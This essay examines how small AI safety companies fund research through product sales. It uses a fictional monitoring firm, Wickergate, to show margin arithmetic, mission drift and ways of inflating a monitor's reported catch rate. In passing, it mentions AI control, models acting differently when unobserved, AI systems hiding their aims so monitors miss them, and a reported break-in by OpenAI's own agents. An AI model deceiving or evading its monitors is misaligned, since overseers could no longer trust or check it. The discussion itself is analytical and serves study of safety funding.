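# Selling an AI Product to Fund Safety Work: Incentives, Disclosure Duties and Conflicts of Interest in Small Companies

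## How small AI companies come to pay for safety research with sales

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by mistake, through misuse, or because a system pursues something its makers did not intend. Most safety researchers are paid through grants or by large AI developers. A few small companies instead sell a product, or sell shares to investors who expect the product to succeed, and spend part of the money on research. To get that money, they must persuade customers and investors that their systems are capable and safe, and they earn more when people believe them.

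Safety research ranges from theory to ordinary engineering. Some researchers test whether a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. Others build monitors, which are programs that check what an AI system is doing and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. Redwood Research is a non-profit laboratory whose work includes "AI control", or methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is working against the people who run it.

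### Why the research rarely earns money

People who want to do good tend to assume they should start a non-profit. *Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the real difference between non-profits and companies is what each can get paid for. Companies can sell only excludable goods, meaning goods they can withhold from people who don't pay, and only to customers who have money.

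Much safety research is hard to fund by selling the results. If a team publishes a reliable method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing. If the method averts a disaster, most of the people who benefit will be members of the public, whom the team can't charge. The team could keep the method secret and sell it, but then fewer developers would use it.

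A monitoring tool is easier to sell than safety research because the seller can switch it off when a customer stops paying, and the customer benefits directly, for example when it prevents a database from being deleted. So the safety work that sells is mostly work that protects the buyer. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, runs a fund that invests in companies selling safety tools. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that safety must become profitable in order to spread, but that the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from AI systems with the wrong aims, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". This admission carries more weight because it goes against his financial interest.

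### Who pays for it now

Philanthropists pay for most of the safety research done outside the large developers. The biggest grant-maker is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. The next-largest funder in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the OpenAI Foundation, at an expected $250 million, though Manifund describes many of the bulletin's numbers as best guesses. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defends the arrangement in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy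 boom* by arguing that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI and that companies should not regulate themselves.

Government funding is smaller and often goes to universities. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million for university-led research.

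The large developers employ their own safety researchers, and some technology companies also fund outside researchers. According to Manifund, the chip maker Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing over five years for British research, and Mercor, which runs a platform of hired experts, has a $5 million fund. Mercor's fund is open to small start-ups that do not sell AI training data.

The remaining sources of funding are investors and customers, and neither pays for research as such. An investor buys a share of future profits. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new safety organisations, gives non-profits up to $3 million to get started and also invests up to $5 million, sometimes much more, in companies. A customer pays for the product, and the company decides what to do with the margin.

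Grants for safety research are growing fast, so it is fair to ask why a company would rely on sales. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research group funded by grants, won that amount in commitments in a single year. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for founders to take on safety problems "that no one owns", offers seed-stage organisations between $2 million and $20 million. A founder with a good research record who says that grants are out of reach should probably expect to be asked why.

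Still, grants have drawbacks. One funder supplies most of the money, and several others, including the OpenAI Foundation, do not take open applications for safety work. The Long-Term Future Fund, which for years made small grants to individuals and new groups, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers cited friction over grants to for-profit companies as one reason. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

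The money also depends on how well the companies being studied do. Berger expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across many causes besides safety, if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own agents and is partly funded by Coefficient. Anthropic has since listed at a record $1.5 trillion, but WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

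### Why some founders turn to products

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for products that meaningfully increase the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) and also make a profit. Part of his argument is about money. He expects that a team could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and he guesses that venture capitalists (investors who buy shares in young companies) move faster than philanthropists. He also compares the possible market with IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10% of the size of the IT industry.

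Selling also lets a company learn from real failures, because a monitor running inside many customers' systems encounters more of them than a laboratory could easily collect. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in AI safety and helps them found companies, makes the same point in *AI safety needs startups* and adds that venture funding is much larger than philanthropic funding.

Hobbhahn argues that selling products is a reasonable idea if what customers want is close to what reduces extreme risk. Otherwise, he calls it "an actively bad idea", because the company drifts towards whatever sells. He thinks the two are most likely to match in monitoring, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

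Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people entering the field, is more doubtful. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, she writes that non-profit funding distorts incentives slightly, since funders at least want to improve the world, and that for-profit funding distorts them massively, since customers want their own problems fixed today. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, one reader recommends the for-profit form for auditing and testing, where quick feedback from clients improves the work. Another replies that such feedback only shows whether the customer's immediate problem went away. Both seem right to me, and the disagreement comes down to how closely a product's buyers resemble the people the research is meant to protect.

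### Three kinds of company

Some companies sell safety tools. Ralston's fund, for example, has backed Lucid Computing, whose technology gives customers cryptographic proof of where an AI system is running, and Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses against cyberattacks. At companies like these the research and the product overlap, so a better detection method also makes a better product. But they have an incentive to overstate how well their tools work, because sales rise with buyers' confidence.

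Testing companies are paid to examine other companies' models and report what they find. Apollo Research began as a testing company and has started to build monitors as well while converting into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit named in its charter alongside shareholders' interests. A testing company uses its research directly in its tests. But the client who pays for the report usually hopes for a favorable one, and can hire another tester next time.

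A company can also sell an ordinary AI product, such as a writing assistant or a transcription service, and spend part of the income on safety research that its customers never asked for. Conjecture, a small London start-up, tried this. The research is purely a cost to such a company. Customers would not notice if the research stopped, and the product earns more as it becomes more capable, whether or not it becomes safer. One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay defends a version of this approach in which founders first build whatever sells, then use the extra capital and a bigger team to build the safety product. That works only if the founders still want to build it by then and their investors let them.

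### Who has seen the test results

A small AI company knows things about its product that its buyers and investors do not. Its engineers know which tests they ran, which they dropped, how many cases each test contained and what the failures looked like. A buyer typically gets a demonstration, a percentage on a web page and perhaps a trial period. An investor can ask for the records before investing, but reading them properly takes time and skill that many investors lack.

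Customers learn only slowly from experience how well a monitor works, because a monitor that misses a harmful action raises no alarm. If a customer's AI agents attempt two harmful actions a month, a tool that catches 95% of them will miss about one a year, and a tool that catches 99% will most likely miss none. The customer would have to tell the two products apart by that single miss, which might go unnoticed.

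The rest of the subject needs five terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | A statement that an AI system avoids, detects or limits some harm | "Our filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions." |
| Capability claim | A statement of what an AI system can do and how well | "Our agent fixes half of the software bugs that users report." |
| Conflict of interest | A position in which someone's money or career gives them a reason to reach or report one conclusion rather than another | A tester hopes for next year's contract from the company whose model she is testing. |
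| AI washing | Overstating what a product's AI does, or whether it uses AI at all, to win customers or investors | A firm advertises an "AI contract reviewer" while clerks read the contracts by hand. |
| Safetywashing | Presenting work as safety progress when it is mainly something else, such as general capability | A team makes its coding agent crash less often and announces an advance in AI safety. |

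A conflict of interest can exist even when everyone is honest and correct, and people can remove it before it does damage. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies and also funds work on AI policy, which could raise or lower the value of those companies. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving therefore donates all of its shares in them, by default, to a charity that buys mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) confirms the commitment.

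Safetywashing is harder to spot, since the same work can honestly be described as either safety or capability work. In a comment on Hobbhahn's essay, a reader who was thinking of building safety monitors wrote that they might in practice just be tools that make AI reliable enough for commercial use, which a developer with no interest in safety might build anyway. A member of the team building Apollo's monitors agreed that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful, but thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable systems, though neither commenter had data. A fair test, taken from the reader's comment, is whether a team that cared only about capability would have done the same work.

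The law requires a company to disclose some facts, even embarrassing ones, and a court or regulator can punish it if it doesn't. In the United States, for instance, a company that sells shares may not make a false statement about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding whether to invest. It also may not leave out a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Other disclosures are voluntary, such as publishing full test results or inviting an outside evaluator to test the company's AI system, and managers can stop them whenever they want. Often no law requires a company to publish a particular number, but if the company publishes one anyway, the law on false and misleading statements applies.

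### Wickergate, an invented company

Wickergate is fictional. It appears throughout these sections so that the same set of numbers can carry the examples.

Wickergate has twelve staff and sells a tool that monitors AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. The tool flags harmful actions, such as a command that would delete a customer's database. The company raised $6 million in a seed round, its first sizeable sale of shares to outside investors. It costs $4 million a year to run, so the $6 million would last 18 months without any sales.

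Of that $4 million, $1.5 million (37.5%) pays for four safety researchers and their computing, or $375,000 per researcher. Over the 18 months, this comes to $2.25 million of the $6 million raised.

Wickergate's safety claim to buyers is that its tool catches 99% of harmful actions, which amounts to a miss rate (the share of harmful cases that a safety tool fails to flag) of 1%. Everyone in the company who could rerun the test and report a worse figure has a salary that depends on the next sale or the next investor. Buyers cannot tell from the 99% how many actions Wickergate tested, who decided which ones were harmful, or what the false-alarm rate is (the share of harmless cases that the tool flags). The false-alarm rate matters because a tool that flagged every action would catch 100% of the harmful ones.

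## Deciding whether product sales can pay for the safety work

Wickergate's founders want to keep employing four safety researchers, which costs $1.5 million a year. They can raise the money from philanthropists or earn it from sales of their monitor. People who disagree about which is better mostly disagree about incentives, but this section starts with the arithmetic because it determines how long the company will depend on outside funding.

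### How much the company has to sell

Part of each dollar that a customer pays goes straight into serving that customer. For an AI monitor this is mainly the computing that checks the customer's agents, plus support staff. The share left over is the gross margin, g. The company spends a further share of its revenue, c, on everything else apart from safety research, such as salespeople, product engineers and rent. Each dollar of revenue therefore leaves g − c for research, and a safety budget of S requires annual revenue of

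R = S / (g − c)

Take S as Wickergate's $1.5 million and suppose that the gross margin is 0.70, or 70 cents in the dollar.

| Share of revenue spent on everything else (c) | Left for research from each dollar | Annual revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 cents | $7.5 million |
| 0.60 | 10 cents | $15 million |
| 0.65 | 5 cents | $30 million |
| 0.70 | nothing | no amount is enough |

A difference of five cents per dollar of revenue determines whether Wickergate needs $15 million or $30 million in revenue. The research depends on the small gap between the gross margin and c, so a small error in either one matters a lot. If computing became more expensive and the gross margin fell to 0.68, with c at 0.65, Wickergate would need $50 million.

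The founders can't know c in advance. Wickergate already spends $2.5 million a year on things other than research. If it could hold that sum steady while sales grew, revenue of $5.7 million would be enough, since 70% of that covers the company's whole $4 million cost. This is close to the best case, because sales rarely grow that far without more salespeople and engineers. If a typical customer pays $50,000 a year, the founders need about 115 customers in this case, 300 if c is 0.60 and 600 if it is 0.65.

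These figures are hard to compare with real companies because small private firms seldom publish their accounts. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn names several companies whose products fit his argument, including Goodfire, which builds tools for examining the inner workings of models, and Irregular, which tests what models can do in computer security. He gives no revenue for any of them. A founder can find out fairly easily that investors will back such companies, but it is much harder to find out whether customers pay enough to support research.

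### Who pays until then

Wickergate's sales have to cover the product's own costs before they pay for any research. With a 70% margin and $2.5 million of other costs, that takes about $3.6 million of revenue. If the company sells $1 million in its first year, it keeps $700,000 after the cost of serving its customers and loses $3.3 million overall. The investors cover that loss, which includes the entire research budget.

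In return the investors get shares and often a seat on the board. They can also refuse to fund the next round, and they need no contract to do so. Wickergate's $6 million lasts 18 months without sales. Founders usually start raising money well before they run out, so within about a year Wickergate's founders would be showing their sales figures to new investors. *Don't default to nonprofit* favours companies but warns that investors may treat revenue as the goal, when a mission-driven founder should treat it only as a rough sign of value.

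The research is also the easiest thing to cut. Without it, Wickergate would spend $2.5 million a year and the $6 million would last almost 29 months. An extra eleven months can save a company, and a founder with six months of cash left will be tempted to cut the research even if no investor suggests it.

Grants do not create this particular pressure. A $6 million grant, well within the range Project Tailwind offers, would pay the same four researchers for four years if the organisation had no other costs. So a founder who could win such a grant needs a reason for selling a product besides the money.

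Carol's main reason is growth. A non-profit can charge for its services, but it can't legally sell shares, so it can't raise capital against future profits. The usual counterargument is tax. A donor who pays tax at 37% can give an untaxed dollar to a charity but has only 63 cents left to invest after tax, so the charity receives about 59% more. Carol replies that if the for-profit form adds ten percentage points to the chance of growing tenfold, that gain matters far more than the tax advantage, since it raises expected size by 90%. But the ten points are only an illustration. The calculation also measures only size, so it favours the company only if the larger organisation is still doing the safety work.

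A grant-maker at Longview Philanthropy argues in the comments that Carol understates the drawbacks of companies, and that if much more money is coming, this may be the easiest time in history to found an ambitious non-profit. Someone at Manifund replies that more money won't fix slow grant-making, and describes waiting weeks or months while two funders each asked why the other wasn't paying.

Manifund is a non-profit funded mostly by a 5% fee on the donations it handles. The fee gives it some of the feedback that a company gets, with no shareholders to satisfy. A margin this thin needs high volume, since an organisation charging 5% would have to handle $30 million of donations to earn $1.5 million.

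### Raising money and selling nothing

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tried to avoid commercial pressure by having no customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. The founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024).

Investors accepted this. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh), citing The Economist, reports that SSI raised $1 billion within four months, later reached a valuation of $32 billion, and has now raised $8 billion in all, including $5 billion from Nvidia. SSI expects the money to increase its computing tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (FutureSearch,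 2026) estimates that SSI has roughly 50 staff, or about $160 million raised per employee, and notes that it has released no model, product or paper in more than two years.

Even so, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), published in late August, described SSI's investors as pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product and said a first model was expected within days. The model did not appear, and FutureSearch now puts the chance that SSI will show anything this year at 8%. Sutskever has kept to his plan so far, but a founder with less money and fame might not be able to.

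Having no customers also removes a check on SSI's safety work. The company publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether the work is any good, and it has no buyers who would complain if the work failed.

SSI is unusual in its scale, but less unusual in having nothing to sell. Singh reports that 29 new research laboratories founded within a two-year period raised a total of $23 billion, and that under 35% had released anything commercial. So investors will now fund research without sales, at least when well-known researchers promise very capable AI. Wickergate, which has twelve staff and a monitor, is offering them something much smaller.

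### What a product can teach the researchers

Selling makes more sense if the product improves the research as well as paying for it, and most of Hobbhahn's argument is about this. He requires the match between what customers want and what reduces extreme risk to last until AGI, which here means systems that can competently carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. He expects these systems to descend from today's models, so he thinks lessons learned now will still apply.

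Hobbhahn gives some technical reasons. A monitor for coding agents can read the commands that an agent sends to other software. He expects those commands to stay readable for longer than models' written reasoning, which may one day stop making sense to people. Tools for running tests depend little on the design of the model being tested. Companies already buy access controls for sensitive files to stop thieves and dishonest staff, and these controls would also hinder an AI system working against its owners.

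Hobbhahn calls the assumption that lessons carry over "very load-bearing". He says anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical progress should reject his conclusion. He would keep theoretical work and most policy work in non-profits. Some other work might support a small consultancy but never grow enough to interest investors.

Hobbhahn expects automated research to cost between $10 million and $100 million, though he admits that automated systems still need too much human help to use computing on that scale. At c = 0.60 and the same 70% margin, a company would need $100 million of sales to cover the lower figure and $1 billion to cover the higher one. Almost no young company could earn that in time. His point is therefore an argument for raising capital, and it favours products only because they attract investors. He would like philanthropists to pay for the parts that mainly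 produce research, and private investors to pay for the parts with a clear business case.

Paying customers can also correct a team that is wrong about what is useful. BlueDot Impact argues that a research group can last for years by persuading grant-makers and other researchers that its ideas are good, without showing that anyone would use the results. A company finds out sooner, because nobody buys its product. The products BlueDot suggests include guardrails that block harmful outputs while a system is running, audits of models, and insurance priced according to safety. BlueDot has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a programme for founders, and so does one of the essay's writers, who is building a safety company. BlueDot concedes that markets price safety terribly without regulation.

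Customers can give feedback only on what they notice. Suppose a Wickergate customer's agents take 100,000 actions a month, two of them harmful, and the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%. The customer gets about 1,000 false alarms a month and asks for fewer. Wickergate makes the tool less sensitive, which halves the false alarms but raises the miss rate from 1% to 3%. The customer now gets 500 fewer false alarms a month and about one more missed harmful action every two years. Almost any customer would be pleased with the change, and Wickergate would conclude that it had improved its product.

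This is Woods's worry in practice, and she adds that moving fast doesn't help if the direction is wrong. The company here can correct for that by testing its miss rate and refusing to let it rise, but then it has to turn down a paying customer's request.

### How a company talks itself into drifting

*The case for AGI safety products* argues for selling such products, but Hobbhahn also worries that a company doing so can get "pulled sideways" towards more profitable work. A firm that sells safety tests to the large developers will find that they also want capability tests and training environments that make models more capable, and that they will pay more for these. Or there may be too few large developers to support the firm, so it starts selling to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with extreme risk.

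This can happen even when the founders are sincere, because there is a decent argument for each step. One is that capability work helps the company grow, which increases the safety budget. Another is that monitoring for ordinary errors teaches the team to build better monitors. Hobbhahn says that both arguments can be true and that it is really hard to tell when they are. He lists this motivated reasoning among the main ways such companies fail, and says he is personally concerned about it.

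A company whose product has nothing to do with its research is more likely to neglect the research, because it can always be postponed to meet the product's urgent needs. When a large customer threatens to leave, it makes sense to move a researcher onto the problem for a month. Later, some staff who joined to build the product and some investors who funded only the product will ask why the company still employs researchers.

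In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder of Coordinal Research describes going back and forth on this question for three years. The founder had hoped a company would bring in money to hire safety researchers, but found few large markets outside computer security and model testing that also touched important safety problems. Coordinal works on automating safety research, which could easily turn into automating AI research in general. When the founder wrote, Coordinal had been moving towards becoming a non-profit for two months, though the founder was still unsure.

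### Whether a safety tool mainly speeds up AI

If the company stays on course and its monitor works, customers will trust AI agents with more and run more of them. Ralston regards this as the goal. He notes that an estimated five billion passengers boarded aeroplanes last year, hardly thinking about it, because decades of work had made flying safe, and he expects the growth of AI to stall unless someone reduces its risks. Critics accept this prediction, but they consider a tool dangerous if it removes the unreliability that holds back AI's spread.

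For harms that a monitor can detect, the two effects are easy to compare, because the harm that gets through is proportional to the number of agents multiplied by the miss rate. If Wickergate's customers had no monitor before, and the tool really misses only 1% of harmful actions, they could run 20 times as many agents and suffer a fifth of the original harm. They would have to run 100 times as many agents for the harm to return to its original level. At a miss rate of 20%, five times as many would be enough. The comparison is less favourable if the tool replaces people who used to check the agents' work.

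When the monitor can't detect a harm, extra use only adds risk. The monitor might miss nearly 100% of the harms caused by an AI system that had learned to hide its aims, and these are the cases that worry safety researchers most. A founder who wants to count the tool as a defence against such systems needs evidence that it catches deliberate concealment, not only deleted databases.

In the comments on Hobbhahn's essay, the reader who was considering building monitors pointed out that good monitors make the underlying models more profitable to develop. The member of Apollo's team replied that hundreds of people at the large developers already work full time on advancing the most capable systems. One small company probably adds very little to that. But Wickergate's contribution to safety comes from the same few hundred customers, so if its founders dismiss the harm because their influence is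 small, they have to discount the good for the same reason.

Another commenter considers the effect an advantage. People in the field often call the extra cost of a safe system over an unsafe one a tax. If safety work makes AI more valuable, the tax is negative, and companies will pay for safety without being forced to.

Commenters on *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* offer a more useful test, based on what a company builds. One first claimed that every company founded by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, then narrowed this to companies building general-purpose AI at the frontier. Another thought that very few start-ups do harm, and that the harmful ones bet on very powerful AI or on speeding up AI research. He added that people who worry about AI safety are especially likely to found such companies, because they saw early how important those technologies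 were. By this standard, a monitor for coding agents looks fairly harmless, but automated safety research, which Hobbhahn also recommends, needs much more care.

### Questions to settle before choosing

Carol and Woods give opposite advice to a founder who is unsure. Carol would take customers' money wherever someone can pay, and turn to donations only for things that nobody will buy. Woods would try the non-profit form first. Woods's default seems safer when a grant is within reach, because a non-profit can become a company later, as Apollo did, while a company that wants to become a non-profit has to deal with shareholders who paid for their shares. A founder who wants to sell from the start should be able to answer these questions:

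- Who benefits from the research, and can any of them pay? This is Carol's question. Wickergate's customers will pay to protect their databases. None of them has asked for research on models that deceive monitors.
- When the product gets better for its buyers, does the extreme risk fall as well? Wickergate can say yes if it improves detection, and no if it only reduces false alarms.
- What would the researchers work on if the product didn't exist? If the answer is something quite different, the company is paying for research with an unrelated business and should expect the business to win most arguments.
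- What value of c does the plan assume, and what happens to the research if the true figure is five points higher?
- Could a grant pay for the same team? If so, the product has to offer something else, such as data from real failures.

The founders can investigate some of these questions before choosing a legal form. Hobbhahn suggests that funders first pay for a six-month exploration. If the research turns out to make a good product, the team forms a public benefit corporation and the money becomes an investment; otherwise, the team forms a non-profit and the money becomes a donation. He says several existing programmes come close to this, including Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab.

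Six months would cost $750,000 for Wickergate's four researchers. That is long enough to ask twenty companies for a paid trial, measure the computing each one uses, and see whether the failures the monitor records are useful to the researchers, but too short to find out what c will be once the company has a sales team. The founders should write down at the start which results would make them give up on the product, since after six months of work on it they will want it to succeed. An investor whose money turns into shares only if they form a company will also want it to succeed, so it would be better to have a philanthropist pay for the trial.

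## How fundraising and sales change what a company says about safety

At Wickergate, a customer who pays $50,000 a year leaves $35,000 after the cost of serving that customer, so eleven more customers would pay for one of the four safety researchers, before any extra spending on sales. If a higher catch rate on the website would win those customers, a founder who cares about safety has an excuse for inflating the figure that a greedier founder lacks, because the money would keep a safety researcher employed.

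Some founders make things up. US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI did work people were doing by hand. But a company can also end up with a misleading figure through choices that each look reasonable to the people making them.

### Reporting the best of many tests

Suppose that Wickergate's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions, and that its engineers test it on ten separate sets of 100 such actions. The number caught varies by chance from set to set, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so 87 and 93 are both ordinary scores. The best of the ten sets will average 94.3%, by an exact binomial calculation. If Wickergate publishes only that set, it will on average report a miss rate under 6%, when the true rate is 10%.

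Small test sets make the problem worse. A tool that catches 90% of harmful actions will catch every one in a set of 20 about 12% of the time. With ten such sets, there is a 73% chance that at least one score is perfect, and the company could then truthfully say that its tool had caught every harmful action in a test. Sets of 100 are harder to exploit, because this tool would score 99% or better by luck only about once in 3,100 sets, so the company would need more than luck to claim 99%. If the company pooled all 1,000 cases from ten sets of 100, the result would usually be within two points of 90%.

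A company can report an inflated score without anyone cheating. Suppose its engineers write ten equally good versions of the detection rules, score each on its own set of 100 cases and ship the winner. The winner's score will include four or five points of luck. Honest engineers will still report it, because it is the score of the product they are shipping. They could remove the luck by testing the winner again on new cases, but that takes time and will probably lower the figure. A founder who is meeting investors next week is unlikely to ask for a retest.

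### Choosing what counts as a failure

A company can also raise its score without running another test, by changing what it counts as a detection. Suppose Wickergate's test contains 200 harmful actions. The monitor flags 178 before the agent carries them out, flags 14 afterwards and misses the other 8. A customer who wants to protect its database cares mostly about the 178, which is 89%. If Wickergate also counts the 14 late flags, it can report 96%.

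Wickergate could argue that a late alarm still counts as a catch, because staff can restore a deleted database from a backup. That would raise the figure to 96%. The engineers could then decide that 6 of the 8 remaining misses were not really harmful, perhaps because the deleted files were temporary. Dropping those 6 from the test would raise the figure to 99%, or 192 out of 194.

Each decision has some justification, but the engineers reviewed only the misses. If they had reviewed the 192 flagged actions just as strictly, they would probably have found some harmless ones there too.

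The choice of denominator matters even more. The customer described earlier has agents that take 100,000 actions a month, two of them harmful. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99.998% of those actions correctly, so a company that advertises this kind of "accuracy" has told the customer nothing about whether its monitor catches harmful actions. Regulators have already acted against Pieces Technologies, which sells AI to hospitals, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, over flattering figures.

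### Calling general performance "safety"

AI models get better at most things as developers spend more on training them, and a company can present some of that improvement as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the scope for doing this. They scored 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then gave each model a capability score, using the single combination of test scores that best separated the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation.

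They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each of a range of safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
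|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising very capable AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its conversation suits human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get round its rules | −31.4% |
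| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability about as closely as mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, track each other (a correlation of 81.5%). Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks also closely track general capability, and that intuition does not reliably identify which ones.

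A high correlation means that a developer can improve the score by training a bigger model, with no safety research. The property can still be valuable, since people are better off with models that avoid misconceptions. The models in the study also ranged from tiny to large, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be among a few similar products.

Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons why people mislabel capability work as safety research. Readers tend to accept the label on whatever a well-known safety team publishes, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their projects in the terms that grant-makers like. Because of the last reason, a founder can't escape the problem by choosing grants over sales.

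Warnings from a benchmark's designers don't help much either. The bias test BBQ includes questions with clear answers only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that measure bias. Scores on the clear questions have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported them as a safety result.

In a small company, this is most likely to happen when the product runs on somebody else's model. Suppose Wickergate's monitor runs on a model rented from a large developer. The developer releases a better model, and the monitor's miss rate falls from 10% to 6% without any work by Wickergate's four researchers. Customers needn't care who made the product safer, but a donor or investor who is paying for the research should. They can ask how well the rented model does alone, with only a short instruction to flag harmful actions. Wickergate's contribution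 is the difference between that score and the monitor's.

### Keeping methods and results private

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Competitors copy methods, and an attacker who knew which commands trigger Wickergate's alarm would avoid them. A safety company may also worry that its findings could help someone build a dangerous system. For this reason, Conjecture published a policy in 2022 that restricts what its staff share. But results are easier to share than methods. Wickergate could say how many harmful actions it tested and how many it missed without revealing its detection rules.

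The best evidence on how much young companies publish comes from health care, where researchers can count papers and registered trials. *Stealth research* (2019), by Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and John Ioannidis, examined 47 health companies, 18 current and 29 former "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion). It searched a medical database for papers the companies had helped to write, and counted those with at least 50 citations as highly cited. According to Muoio, in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data*, 22 of the 47 had no highly cited papers and three had no peer-reviewed papers at all, while the genetics company 23andMe had 107. MedTech Dive reports that the 22 companies without highly cited papers included 10 of the 18 current unicorns and 12 of the 29 former ones.

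According to MedCity News, Ioannidis pointed out the lack of peer-reviewed research at Theranos, the blood-testing company, months before The Wall Street Journal accused it of fraud. He and his colleagues argue that secretive companies may offer as much room for fraud and hype as for real innovation, The Stanford Daily reports.

Citation counts are a crude measure, however. New papers have not had time to reach 50 citations, and one of the three companies with no papers, Oscar Health, sells insurance, so it had less medical research to publish than Theranos did.

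*Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022) studied 224 American companies closer to Wickergate's size. Each had raised at least one round of $2 million or more, and their average age was 7.7 years. The study added up each company's registered clinical trials and its filings with the US medical regulator, then counted the numerical claims on its website.

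In the study, 98 companies (44%) had no trials and no filings, but 32 of these still made at least one numerical claim about patients' health. Across the whole group, a company's trials and filings explained only about 2% of the variation in how many clinical claims it made, and 8% of the variation in how much money it had raised.

However, 43% of the companies made no numerical claims, about three times the share that made health claims with no trials or filings behind them. As Day and colleagues acknowledge, the count also treats trials in which the product failed the same as those in which it worked. It therefore measures whether a company had tested its product in public, and is little guide to how good the product was. Some of the researchers worked at Rock Health, a venture fund and advisory firm that supplied the database.

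For *Voice is the New Blood* (2025), Blatter, Gallois and colleagues studied the early 2023 websites of 25 start-ups that use AI to detect illness from a person's voice. The companies regularly described their technology as effective, reliable and safe, but 68% did not describe the recordings they had used to train it, and only one discussed bias in its data. Blatter and colleagues mostly blame the lack of any standard for describing such data for these omissions. They left out blog posts and linked papers, so some companies may have given the details elsewhere.

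In *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention*, 7 of 10 companies had no publications that met the researchers' criteria. A company with €29.3 million in funding and one with €0.1 million each had two publications.

Three of these studies looked for a link between published evidence and funding or valuation, and none found a meaningful one. Day and colleagues note that investors may be paying for a company's potential. Even so, a founder deciding whether to spend $100,000 on a publishable test would find little in these figures to suggest that it would attract more investment.

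### What silence should tell a buyer

Suppose a buyer asks for test results and the company has none on its website. Two economists studied this problem in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In the simplest version of their argument, each seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost, and buyers know this.

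Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. If every company stays silent, buyers expect 50, so companies above 50 gain by showing their results. Buyers then expect the remaining companies to average 25, so those above 25 show their results too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, and the process continues until every company above 0 has shown its results. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent company has a quality of 0.

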